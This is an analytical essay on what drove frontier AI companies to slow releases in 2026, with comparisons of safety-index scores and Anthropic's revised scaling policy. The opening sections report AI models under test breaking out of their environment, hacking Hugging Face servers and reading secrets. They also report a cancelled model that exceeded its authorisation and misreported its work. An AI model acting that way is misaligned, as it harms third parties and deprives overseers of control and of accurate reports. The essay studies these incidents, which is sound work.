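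The models turned that server into a message board and then broke through it to reach the internet. Of the exercises they discussed on the board, 93% came from a group of 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Models that were stuck searched other companies' systems for answers. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one and copied four private code repositories. They also read 956 stored secrets in OpenAI's own systems. None of this raised their scores. Most of the models already had the hidden answer, but their written reasoning included the false assumption that the grader would also check how they had found it.

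OpenAI missed other chances to stop the models besides the late-May warnings. The July crash led to repairs but no lasting halt to the tests. OpenAI also had a system for monitoring models' written reasoning but did not run it on these tests. It says the version of that system in use by late August would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face.

### Two slowdowns with different triggers

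OpenAI's first slowdown directly followed the attack. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release, and a longer hold on the largest planned run. The company wrote that its new security work had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Monitoring alone adds roughly 20% to the computing power the monitored work uses. After a serious alert, safety, security and research staff must now pause the activity unless they confirm within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

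Safety staff also gained resources. OpenAI moved employees from other work to security, safety and alignment. It had to rebuild its research systems to a higher security standard before many projects could resume, and it gave priority to safety and alignment projects.

The second slowdown had a different trigger, since Astra took no part in the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, says the company concluded the night before that it could not rule out critical hacking ability in Astra. A model has critical ability if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target from only a general goal. OpenAI paused any internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls. Axios' *OpenAI slows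 release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) notes that the company's own framework required safeguards at this stage. That requirement dates from April 2025 at the latest, when the federal retreat was already under way.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives the test results behind the final rating. Astra used previously unknown flaws to break out of a protected web browser and take control of the computer running it. It refused 91.5% of requests designed to trick it into giving forbidden hacking help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, the earlier model. OpenAI also built a test from the hardest ExploitGym exercises and placed tempting targets outside the assigned task. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol went after those targets 56% of the time, while Astra never did.

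OpenAI judged these protections sufficient and released the model within days, about a month after announcing the slowdown. Only a small group of testers initially got access to its most advanced hacking abilities. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) described the slowdown as possibly the first public case of a frontier company slowing a model specifically over hacking.

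### The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to put GPT-6.1 Astra into ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October. Gangwar (2026) writes in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that the company expected a major improvement over GPT-6 Astra, especially on tasks done without human help. On 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dropped the launch, and the company confirmed this the same day.

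*'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that the new model did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, of whether it stayed within what the user had authorised and whether it accurately reported what it had done. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) adds that it tended to go beyond the original request without checking back for directions.

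Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had improved in other areas, such as "laziness", but "didn't quite meet the bar" on scope and how it described its work to users. Jain also said OpenAI wanted development inside the company to be safe, but had "an extremely high bar" for models it ships to users, according to Geo News' *OpenAI scraps planned October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns* (2026).

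OpenAI has not publicly named the person who made the decision. Japan Today's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* attributes it to concerns the company's researchers raised. This suggests that safety staff started the process, but it does not establish who made the final decision. The *Preparedness Framework* leaves such decisions to executives, but it deals with catastrophic dangers such as large cyberattacks, so it may not have applied to a decision about whether a model is honest with its users.

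The delay was fairly short. GPT-6.2 Astra came out in mid-November, about two to seven weeks after the cancelled launch, depending on which day in October OpenAI had planned for. GPT-6 Astra had been on sale for less than a month when OpenAI cancelled its successor. But OpenAI did not treat the episode as an exception, and said in *Managing frontier AI risk* on 18 November that its stricter requirements were slowing releases.

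### What each explanation predicts

If dangerous capabilities explain OpenAI's restraint, we would expect the company to have held back a model when tests revealed a new danger and released it once the safeguards were ready. This closely matches what happened in August. It fits September less well, because OpenAI was already selling a model with critical hacking ability when it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, and the tests Astra failed measured its conduct, not its capabilities. Capability still mattered indirectly, since a model that works for hours without supervision can do more damage when it exceeds its instructions.

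There is good evidence that the July attack caused a sudden change directed at the failures it exposed. OpenAI paused training, extended its monitoring to the kind of test involved and wrote a new test based on the attack. The model it cancelled had also failed to stay within its authorisation, which resembled the models' behaviour in July. But the attack cannot explain everything, because OpenAI also paused a different model after a smaller failure that outsiders had not noticed. It described this earlier pause on 20 July, the same day its investigators connected their models to Hugging Face. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that the paused model had escaped its test environment and posted to GitHub, a site for sharing code.

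The timing also fits a renewed threat of regulation. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Models Hacked Another Company’s Systems by Mistake* (2026) reported fresh calls for curbs on AI within two days of OpenAI's disclosure. House Democrats wrote to OpenAI and Anthropic about rogue agents, and TechSpot's *OpenAI slows AI development after rogue agents raise alarms* (2026) reported that Senator Bernie Sanders was threatening Senate action. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra one day before its executives joined Trump in signing the safety accord. If OpenAI had launched a model known to exceed its authorisation a few weeks after that, it would have embarrassed everyone who signed.

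If this explanation is right, there should also be a request from an official, or an internal document that mentions one, but neither has become public. OpenAI did plan to have government agencies test Astra for hacking. But the cancelled model had failed on scope and honesty, which the hacking benchmark in Trump's June order does not cover.

State law has a clearer connection to the August slowdown. Fortune (2026) reported that in February a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking California's AI safety law with its model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI denied it and said some wording in its *Preparedness Framework* was ambiguous. The framework's rule on critical models is much plainer, so ignoring it in August would have invited a second complaint that was harder to answer. Nobody has shown that OpenAI's executives reasoned this way.

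Liability before a stock market listing is a weaker explanation. It mainly gives a company a reason to disclose a model's faults, which the company can do and still release the model. OpenAI had just sold GPT-6 Astra with a warning that the model could at times evade human oversight, and it could have added a similar warning to GPT-6.1 Astra. It also cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra shortly before its developer conference, where it has often presented new products. A listing could also have encouraged caution because a second public accident would frighten investors, but no advice from lawyers or bankers about particular launches has emerged to support this.

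Customers' need for reliable agents is the explanation that best fits the September decision. If this need drove the decision, OpenAI would be strictest about faults that paying users notice, and both failed tests concerned such faults. A business cannot safely give work to an agent that does more than it was told and then misreports what it did. OpenAI told shareholders in August that its revenue from businesses had overtaken its revenue from ChatGPT.

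A hypothetical example shows why the delay could have made commercial sense. If OpenAI's revenue were $40 billion a year, losing 1% of it for five weeks would cost about $38 million. If business customers provided half of that revenue and an unreliable agent drove away 1% of their spending, OpenAI would lose $200 million a year. Tsoy's model of AI supply chains predicts this kind of investment in safety even if no safety staff overrule anyone. But customer pressure can't explain the summer's training pauses, since customers don't see how OpenAI secures its research systems.

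A shortage of chips could also have meant that OpenAI lost less by delaying a release. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reports that heavy use of Astra had led OpenAI to stop accepting new subscribers to its $200 Pro plan. A better model would have increased use further. But OpenAI could have released one and limited access to it, as it had done with the Pro plan, so a shortage is at most a contributing reason.

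The public record of 2026 contains no case in which safety staff stopped a launch that executives wanted, as we would expect if safety staff had real authority. Siddiqui reports that by 11 September Sam Altman was discussing a voluntary pause with rival companies, after resignations and public warnings from former researchers. If he already favoured slowing down, safety staff did not need to overrule him. In 2024, by contrast, executives reportedly overrode safety staff's objections to the launches of GPT-4o and o1. The 2026 decisions show that safety tests could stop a launch when the chief executive was receptive, which is a weaker form of influence than a veto.

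The new guidelines may give safety staff more lasting power. On the day of the cancellation, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring companies to document the safety of any frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it. If OpenAI applies this to itself, safety staff would get a regular chance to object long before a launch date is set. The guidelines are at an early stage, and their value will depend on what happens when the documentation is poor and a rival is ahead.

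OpenAI still treats competition as a limit on how far it can hold back. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) summarises a later post in which the company said its pause had hurt its competitive position and that a developer who holds back alone can fall behind. OpenAI asked for limits that would apply to every leading developer, a remedy supported by the race model of Armstrong and colleagues.

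### Anthropic's limits on Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic had already withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public in April 2026 because of its hacking ability, about two months before Trump's June order and three months before the attack on Hugging Face. Neither event can have caused the restriction, so it supports the view that dangerous capabilities can make a company hold back a model without such an accident or a new federal policy.

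The restriction most closely resembles OpenAI's decision to give only selected testers access to Astra's strongest hacking abilities. Both companies acted when a model became unusually good at attacking computers, but OpenAI did so after the federal government returned to the subject and the other company did so before. The comparison is therefore no evidence that such limits required the June order, though the order could have made OpenAI's stricter.

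Anthropic's decision to limit access to Mythos is less useful for explaining GPT-6.1 Astra, because Anthropic was worried about what people might do with Mythos, while OpenAI was worried about what its model did without being asked. Anthropic may also have had a commercial motive, since limiting access can save scarce computing power. The decision did not stop investors from backing Anthropic, which raised a large funding round a month later.

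Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar accidents in the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, according to Axios. Some of these failures may have gone unnoticed or unreported until OpenAI's disclosure made other companies look for them.

### Capability and incidents as confounders

Capability and incidents are confounders, as is competition. The Mythos case suggested that either can renew Washington's interest in AI safety and, at the same time, strengthen safety staff's case inside the company.

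Model capability and incidents both grew throughout the period, so ignoring them makes other causes look too weak when testing time falls and too strong when it rises. Suppose that more capable models would by themselves have added three days of testing to a typical launch in 2025, because there were more dangers to check. If testing time nevertheless fell by eight days, the other causes together removed eleven, but a researcher who ignored capability would count only eight. Now suppose testing time rose by ten days in 2026, eight because of capability and incidents and two because of the government's return. A researcher who ignored both factors would credit the government with all ten.

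Greater capability also works against safety staff in some ways. A more capable model earns more money, so delaying it costs more, and it gives rivals a stronger reason to hurry. Greater capability could therefore reduce safety staff's influence on balance until a model crosses a threshold that obliges the company to act. That would fit OpenAI's record of releasing several increasingly capable models on hurried schedules before Astra's test results led it to slow down.

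Incidents are harder to adjust for because they are partly a result of earlier safety decisions. OpenAI's models reached Hugging Face during tests that the company had not monitored. If safety staff had asked for monitoring in 2025 and executives had refused, the staff's lack of influence then would have helped cause the accident that strengthened them in 2026. No such request is public, but if executives did refuse one, a study that adjusted for incidents would leave out part of the harm the refusal caused.

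## What does comparing companies show?

Dates alone cannot separate the federal retreat from the other causes, so it helps to compare the companies too. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI are all American or American-owned and faced the same change in federal policy. But they differed in how much they needed investors' money, how badly a cheap rival could hurt them and what their legal form required. If investors' demands weakened safety staff, for example, safety work should have suffered more at OpenAI than at Google DeepMind, whose parent, Alphabet, can pay for it out of advertising profits.

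### Three exposures at five companies

OpenAI clearly needed outside money. It spent $34 billion in 2025 on revenue of $13 billion (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO*). It is less clear whether Anthropic did. Mowshowitz notes that it had raised $141 billion, still had most of it, and took in $3.9 billion more cash than it spent in the first half of 2026. But it had committed to buying computing power worth several times its cash, so it still had a reason to keep investors happy.

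Cheap rivals do the most damage where customers can switch easily. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026), a note for investors, reports that businesses had built Anthropic's coding tool deeply into their work, and argues that open-weight models from Meta and DeepSeek could not replace that integration. Zhou (2026), in *The China Clause*, points out that Anthropic nevertheless warned investors about competitors in less regulated countries, who could grow faster if Western rules became stricter.

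Google DeepMind and Meta have no special legal duty to a public mission. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades companies' safety practices, could not tell whether any body at Google DeepMind can stop a release without executives' agreement. They also criticised Meta's safety framework for giving the board no power over releases.

| | Need for outside money | Exposure to cheap rivals | Legal form |
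|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | High: spending far above revenue. Source: Stan | High: R1 undercut o1 on price. Source: DeepSeek | Public benefit corporation under a nonprofit. Source: Delaware Department of Justice |
| Anthropic | High, because of future computing bills. Source: Mowshowitz | Moderate: business customers find it hard to switch. Source: PitchBook | Public benefit corporation with a trust. Source: Anthropic |
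| Google DeepMind | Low: Alphabet's advertising profits. Inferred from its business | Moderate: sells access to Gemini, but advertising pays the bills. Inferred from its business | Ordinary company; no known independent power to stop a release. Source: Future of Life Institute |
| Meta | Low: its own advertising profits. Inferred from its business | High: R1 competed directly with its open Llama models. Source: Axios | Ordinary company; no board power over releases. Source: Future of Life Institute |
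| xAI | High: its owner, SpaceX, sold shares to the public in June 2026. Source: Parekh | Moderate: sells access to Grok. Inferred from its business | Ordinary company since May 2024 at the latest. Source: CNBC |

The middle column is the least certain, because nobody has measured how many customers each company lost to DeepSeek. The first column is a matter of degree, since Alphabet and Meta have borrowed money to build data centres.

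### Difference-in-differences

Difference-in-differences, the method that Cohn and Wardlaw used to study workplace injuries, subtracts the less exposed group's change from the exposed group's. For two companies, the formula is:

Effect = (A₂ − A₁) − (B₂ − B₁)

A is the exposed company and B the less exposed one, while 1 stands for the period before the event and 2 for the period after it. Suppose that A depends on investors, B lives on its own profits, and the figures are days of testing before a typical launch:

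| | Before January 2025 | After January 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, dependent on investors | 20 | 9 | −11 |
| B, living on its own profits | 24 | 19 | −5 |
| Difference | −4 | −10 | −6 |

The formula gives (9 − 20) − (19 − 24) = −6, so A's safety staff lost an estimated six days because of the company's dependence on investors. Comparing the companies only after January 2025 would show a gap of ten days, but four of those days separated them before then.

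Suppose each company lost four days because of the federal retreat and one because of competition, and A lost another six because of investors. Both companies lost the retreat's four days, so the subtraction removes them. The answer would still be six if each company had lost eight days to the retreat, or none. Difference-in-differences can therefore estimate the extra effect of capital or competition, but not an effect that all the companies share.

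Measuring the shared effect would require a company that was not exposed to it. Such a company, C, would face the same competition as B and also fund itself from profits, but its government would not have changed its policy. If C lost one day of testing, comparing B with C would give (−5) − (−1) = −4 days, the true effect of the federal retreat.

Even the six-day estimate is ambiguous, because the formula gives the same answer in two different cases. Investors may have become more demanding in 2025 and caused the loss of those six days. Or their demands may have stayed the same while the retreat did more damage at A, because managers already under pressure to grow made fuller use of their new freedom. In the second case, A lost all ten days because of the retreat, and a government that reversed it would restore all ten.

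The method also assumes that, without its dependence on investors, A would have lost as many days as B. That assumption would be doubtful if A alone already showed a trend before the period being compared, like the decline at OpenAI before the 2024 election.

### Scores in four editions of the AI Safety Index

Outsiders do not have figures for days of testing. The best available substitute is the index from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that wants binding safety rules for AI. Independent experts grade each company from F (0) to A+ (4.3) in six domains, such as risk assessment and safety frameworks, and the overall score is the average of the six. The first edition, *FLI AI Safety Index 2024* (2024), was the only one to appear before Trump revoked Biden's order. The second and third, both titled *AI Safety Index* (2025), appeared in July and December 2025.

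| | December 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 | Change over the whole period |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.13 | 2.64 | 2.67 | 2.66 | +0.53 |
| OpenAI | 1.32 | 2.10 | 2.31 | 2.28 | +0.96 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.55 | 1.76 | 2.08 | 2.01 | +0.46 |
| Meta | 0.65 | 1.06 | 1.10 | 1.32 | +0.67 |
| xAI | 0.75 | 1.23 | 1.17 | 0.65 | −0.10 |
| Number of indicators | 42 | 33 | 35 | 37 | |
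| Number of reviewers | 7 | 6 | 8 | 7 | |
| End of evidence | Before 11 December 2024 | 24 June 2025 | 8 November 2025 | 3 June 2026 | |

The average score of the five companies rose from 1.28 to 1.78 while the federal government was withdrawing from AI safety. The last edition's evidence ends the day after Trump's June 2026 order on frontier models, so OpenAI's slowdowns that summer cannot explain the rise. But scores might have risen further without the federal withdrawal.

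The institute also changed its methods. It cut the number of indicators by nine after the first edition and added two in 2026, on safety incidents and military use. By contrast, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scored 13 companies on how much they disclose about their models, found that companies did worse than before. Stanford had made several indicators stricter that year and added four companies, so this decline is no easier to interpret than the rise in the institute's index.

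Comparing companies solves part of this problem. If a stricter marking scheme takes 0.3 points from every company, subtracting one company's score from another's removes that effect, just as it removes the effect of the federal retreat, but some of the effect remains if the scheme affects some companies more than others, as an indicator on military use probably would.

### Did self-funded companies do better?

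If investors' demands weakened safety, the two self-funded companies, Google DeepMind and Meta, should have improved more than the three that were raising money. Whether they did depends on when the comparison ends. By July 2025, the three fundraising companies had gained an average of 0.28 points more than the self-funded ones. By December 2025 the difference was 0.16 points, and by July 2026 the fundraising companies had gained 0.10 points less.

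The last figure depends on including xAI. Without xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic gained 0.18 points more than the self-funded pair. With xAI included, moving Anthropic to the self-funded group, on the grounds that it had spent little of its investors' money, changes the figure only from −0.10 to −0.12. Neither group scored consistently higher in July 2026, when the companies that raised money ranked first, second and last of the five.

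The other two exposures give clearer differences, but neither is convincing. OpenAI and Meta, rated as most exposed to cheap rivals, gained 0.52 points more than the rest. Both started with low scores for their size and had easy improvements to make, such as publishing better documents. That is a likelier reason for their larger gains than competition from cheap rivals.

OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies with a legal duty to a public purpose, gained 0.40 points more on the index than the other three. We would expect this if legal form protected safety work. However, some of the advantage comes from how the index is scored, because one indicator is whether a company's structure puts safety ahead of profit.

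### Documents improved before testing did

Economic theory predicts that companies will cut less visible safety work, and overall scores could hide those cuts. Two of the index's domains allow a rough check. Between December 2024 and July 2025, the five companies' grades for safety frameworks rose by an average of about one point, the difference between a D and a C. Their grades for risk assessment, which covers testing, fell by an average of about 0.1 points.

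That fits the theory, but the gap appeared in the same months as the biggest change in the indicators. Over the following year, when the indicators were more stable, both domains improved by nearly 0.4 points, so the grades show no sign that companies were still shifting effort from tests to documents.

The grades may also be too crude to show such a shift. OpenAI received a C for risk assessment in both December 2024 and July 2025, although the Financial Times reported on its shorter tests between those dates. The index covers whether a company runs certain kinds of test and whether outsiders take part, but it has no indicator for how much time testers get or whether executives listen to them. Reviewers must also assume that official reports are truthful, because the institute cannot check them.

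### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Individual decisions are easier to interpret than averages, and the three companies that have received less attention so far each changed their practice at a roughly known date.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in the spring of 2025 without the safety report it had promised. Google DeepMind did not need investors' money, so such a lapse can happen without the kind of capital pressure that OpenAI faced. Competition and the federal retreat both remain possible causes. In the next edition of the index, the company gained less than any of the other four, and *Google DeepMind Falls Behind OpenAI in Latest Safety Review* (Hardin, 2025) reported its drop to third place. The company recovered somewhat by November 2025, after answering the institute's survey and sharing details of its whistleblowing policy. No change in its funding would explain either the lapse or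 the recovery.

Meta rose from sixth to fourth place between the last two editions of the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, helped by a more detailed safety framework. Federal policy is unlikely to explain the improvement, because the federal government was trying to stop states from regulating AI during those months. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, is a more likely explanation. The Institute linked the fuller frameworks at five companies, including Meta, to approaching deadlines in American and European law. Its reviewers were less impressed by Meta's treatment of dissent, and pointed to the company's active enforcement of an agreement that stopped someone from criticising it.

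xAI had only a draft framework in the summer of 2025 and published a finished one by early November. That was during the federal retreat too, at a company with no legal duty to put safety first. But its grade for safety frameworks stayed at D+, and by July 2026 it had slipped to D. Reviewers found that no procedure linked xAI's danger thresholds to its decisions on releases, and they saw no evidence of a meaningful safety team. A framework of that kind gives safety staff very little to appeal to.

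xAI's overall score then fell by 0.52 points, the largest drop among the five in any edition. xAI's new owner, SpaceX, was preparing to sell shares, so the timing fits capital pressure. The domain grades suggest a more ordinary explanation for part of the fall. xAI lost a full point in governance and another in information sharing, but only 0.3 in risk assessment. It had also failed to answer the institute's survey for the first time, and answering the survey is one of the indicators for information sharing. Meta, which had not answered in 2025, did so in 2026 and gained most in that same domain. Some of the reversal between the two companies therefore reflects which of them filled in a questionnaire.

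The companies' promises to stop developing a model if it became too dangerous changed more uniformly. By June 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned such promises, as Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) also reported. Two of these companies were raising money and two were not, and only two had a legal duty to a public purpose, so neither capital nor legal form easily explains why all four moved the same way. A shared pressure, such as competition or the federal retreat, is a more plausible explanation, but difference-in-differences cannot measure the effect of a pressure that all four companies faced. The companies may also have copied one another. One reviewer thought Anthropic's change had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

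### What five companies can prove

A permutation test measures how easily chance could produce a pattern in such a small group of companies. Researchers list every way the exposure could have been distributed among the companies and calculate the share that give a result at least as strong as the observed one. That share is the p-value, and the usual threshold is 0.05, or one in twenty.

OpenAI is the only one of the five companies under a nonprofit's control, and it also improved the most. But if nonprofit control were assigned to one of the five at random, it would have a one in five chance of falling on the company that improved the most, so the p-value is 0.2. A one-sided test, which looks for an effect in one direction only, cannot give a lower p-value when only one of five companies is under a nonprofit's control.

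OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies with a public purpose, had the second-largest combined gain of the ten possible pairs, which again gives a p-value of 0.2. The claim that companies raising money improved less has a p-value of 0.5 over the whole period, meaning that half of all possible groupings would have supported it at least as well as the actual one. A sixth company would help a little, because if three of the six were exposed, there would be 20 possible groupings and a perfect match would give a p-value of exactly 0.05.

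The test also assumes that any company was equally likely to be the exposed one, but companies chose how to fund themselves. Founders who want to grow as fast as possible will probably raise more money and also allow less time for safety testing. Investors would then seem to cause a rush that the founders had started.

Differences in founders' values are less of a problem if their effect is constant. If Anthropic's founders always allow five more days of testing than OpenAI's leaders, both before and after January 2025, those days don't affect a comparison of how much each company's testing time changed. But founders' values would distort the comparison if they also determined how a company reacts to pressure. Careful founders might refuse to shorten tests when a rival hurries, and their company would then appear less exposed to competition.

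Rivals' reactions to one another also distort the comparison. In the earlier example, company A lost six days of testing because of its investors. If B had cut two more days to keep up with A, B would have lost seven days in all, and the formula would give −11 − (−7) = −4. The estimate would be too small because A's investors also indirectly caused B's two extra days of cuts. Frontier companies watch one another's launches closely, so this probably happens often.

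### Can foreign companies or other laws supply the comparison?

Chinese companies could serve as company C because they did not lose the prospect of American federal rules in the way that American companies did. Only one Chinese company, Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), appears in all four editions of the index. Its score fell by 0.23 points while the American average rose by 0.50. Taken literally, this would mean that the federal retreat improved safety at American companies by 0.73 points.

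That conclusion is not credible. China has its own binding AI rules, which changed over the same period, and the institute acknowledged in July 2025 that its indicators favor self-regulation and disclosure, which are less common among Chinese companies. It later gave reviewers a guide to Chinese regulation. Z.ai's score fell from 1.11 to 0.62 and returned to 1.12 within a year, and DeepSeek's rose by 0.65 points and then fell by 0.55. These swings are larger than most effects anyone would hope to detect.

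France's Mistral would be a closer match, but the institute first graded it in July 2026, so there is no earlier score to compare. Mistral came last of nine companies, which is weak evidence against European regulation because the institute stopped collecting evidence two months before the European Commission could fine anyone under the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models.

Comparing the American companies can't show the effect of the European and Californian rules either, because those rules bind most of the same companies. Suppose the rules gave each company's safety staff three extra days of testing while the federal retreat took away four. Every company would lose one day overall, so subtracting one company's change from another's would cancel out both effects.

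The companies did differ on the EU's voluntary code of practice, which sets out how companies can comply with the AI Act. Meta had not signed it by November 2025, whereas OpenAI had promised to in July. Meta's score then rose by 0.22 points while OpenAI's fell by 0.03, the opposite of what we would expect if signing made a company safer. But this is weak evidence about the effect of signing, because Meta had much more room to improve, chose not to sign, and had to comply with the AI Act anyway.

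Size thresholds are more promising. SB 53 places its main duties on the largest developers, so researchers could compare companies just above its threshold with those just below it. Both groups face the same federal policy, so the comparison would measure the effect of the state law, not the federal retreat. But if it showed that legal duties made executives grant more of their safety staff's requests, it would be more plausible that losing the prospect of federal duties made them grant fewer. Researchers would need enough developers near the threshold and records of what their safety staff had asked for.

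## What reasons do companies and their staff give?

Comparing the companies could not explain why four of the five had weakened or dropped their promises to stop developing a model that became too dangerous. But Anthropic published its reasons at length, and executives and former employees have explained other decisions, sometimes under oath. These accounts can point directly to a motive, but people tend to give reasons that suit them.

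### Testing an explanation against one case

Process tracing tests rival explanations of a single decision. The researcher works out what each explanation implies about documents, meetings and testimony, then looks for that evidence. An explanation that fails a hoop test is ruled out, but one that passes gains little support. For example, a murder suspect must have been in town that night, but so were thousands of innocent people. A smoking gun is evidence that would hardly exist unless the explanation were true, so finding it comes close to proof. Its absence means little, because most guilty people don't leave such evidence.

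The arithmetic comes from Bayes' rule:

Odds after = odds before × (chance of the evidence if the explanation is true ÷ chance if it is false)

Take the claim that the federal retreat contributed to a company's decision to weaken a safety rule, and start with even odds. These are invented figures for two kinds of evidence:

| Evidence | Chance if the claim is true | Chance if it is false | Belief if found | Belief if missing |
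|---|---|---|---|---|
| A public statement that blames politics | 90% | 60% | 60% | 20% |
| A private memo that cites the weaker federal threat | 10% | 0.5% | 95% | 47% |

The public statement is a hoop test, meaning that its absence would weaken the political explanation more than its presence supports it. It raises the probability that politics was the cause only from 50% to 60%, because a company might well blame politics even if the cause was something else. The memo would almost settle the question, but no such memo is public.

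### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published the first version of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It matched levels of dangerous ability with sets of safeguards called AI Safety Levels. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Anthropic's early statement that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if safeguards fall behind. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the last edition before the change, stated the promise explicitly for the third safety level. If a model in training became as capable as one that needed third-level security, Anthropic would pause training until it had that security.

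A footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection and so created a serious risk for the world. The company reasoned that its own models would then add little to the total danger. If it lowered its safeguards, it would have to acknowledge the overall risk, including the risk from its own models, and invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate.

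Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, that the 2023 version of this clause covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless bad actor about to cause a global catastrophe. Anthropic broadened it to cover careless competitors in the second version, dated 15 October 2024, three weeks before Trump's election and three months before R1. The federal retreat therefore can't have prompted the broader clause unless Anthropic had anticipated it.

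On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced its earlier policy in full with *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026). The new version separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic moved the stricter safeguards, including security strong enough to stop theft by well-resourced states, to the recommendations. It also promised a Frontier Safety Roadmap of public but non-binding goals, and a Risk Report on the dangers of its models every three to six months.

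Anthropic still promises, in an appendix, to delay highly capable models in two situations, so PC Gamer overstated the change when it wrote that the company had removed explicit references to pausing.

| Anthropic's position | What it promises |
|---|---|
| It has a clear lead over every rival | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses the lead |
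| Every rival with a comparable model has strong safeguards | To delay until its own safeguards are at least as good |
| Close rivals have weak safeguards | No promise to delay |

Anthropic does not promise to pause in the situation where competitive pressure is greatest. It softened this position slightly in April by adding that it "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases too, wording that appears in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). A safety researcher can quote that sentence in a meeting, but an executive can keep the commitment by strongly considering a pause and then rejecting it.

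### Four accounts of one decision

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for changing its policy. One was a "zone of ambiguity" in the evidence of danger. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high either. Anthropic had supported a large laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were still unclear, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they end. The company had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and rivals to act, but ambiguous results could not persuade them.

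Another reason was what Anthropic called "an anti-regulatory political climate". It wrote that governments had acted slowly on AI safety, that policy had shifted towards competitiveness and growth, and that safety had yet to gain meaningful traction at the federal level.

Anthropic also argued that no company could meet the highest requirements alone. It cited a report on protecting model weights in which the research organisation RAND judged the strictest security standard "currently not possible" and likely to need help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined its own higher levels loosely enough to meet them, but thought this would defeat the policy's purpose.

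In the text of the new policy, Anthropic shifts the emphasis and attributes the change to a collective action problem, in which each company's best choice depends on what the others do. If one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. But Anthropic added that this had not yet happened. The argument is therefore a forecast about competition, and does not show that a rival had already forced Anthropic to overrule its safety staff.

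According to Futurism, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", and that stopping training would not help anyone. Kaplan does not mention regulation in the quoted remarks.

Holden Karnofsky, who led work on the new policy, had pushed for the change since February 2025 and described it mainly as a repair of design flaws. Williams and Freund explain that one flaw was that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because the admission could trigger very costly safeguards or a pause. Karnofsky felt that pressure but did not think it had led Anthropic to make unreasonable judgments. Williams and Freund quote him as saying that sufficient regulation "isn't looking likely", but he regarded this as old news and said it had not prompted the revision.

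These accounts are compatible, but the announcement suggests politics as the cause, Kaplan's remarks suggest competition, and Karnofsky's account suggests a badly designed rule. A researcher who coded only one of them would reach a conclusion that depended on which one they chose. Karnofsky's starting date does not identify the cause, because by February 2025 Trump had revoked Biden's order and DeepSeek had released R1.

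### Why rivals matter more when no rule binds them

Anthropic's argument combines competition and regulation into a single cause. In an invented example, five developers each create a 2% yearly risk of catastrophe, for a total of roughly 10%. If one pauses and its customers move to the other four, each of those might create a 2.5% risk, and the total would still be 10%. The company would have lost its business without making anyone safer. If a law made all five pause, the risk from new models would disappear and none would lose customers to a rival. Competition therefore makes the lone pause ineffective only because no rule binds the competitors. The term kRC in the earlier equation represented this kind of interaction.

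The argument is weaker if the other developers do not fully replace the one that pauses. If their combined risk stayed at 8%, the pause would reduce total risk by two percentage points. A pause might also change what governments do. Williams and Freund argue that it would have been a credible signal of danger and could have prompted action. Karnofsky expected that, in the current climate, a pause would instead make Anthropic look alarmist and make it easier for its rivals to raise money and recruit.

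Anthropic's reasoning also suggests that the federal retreat can matter even if it does not change a company's fear of punishment. Anthropic wanted rules because they would restrain other companies, so losing the prospect of such rules made its own promise harder to keep. The simple theory instead holds that executives listen to safety staff because they fear that rules or lawsuits will punish their own company.

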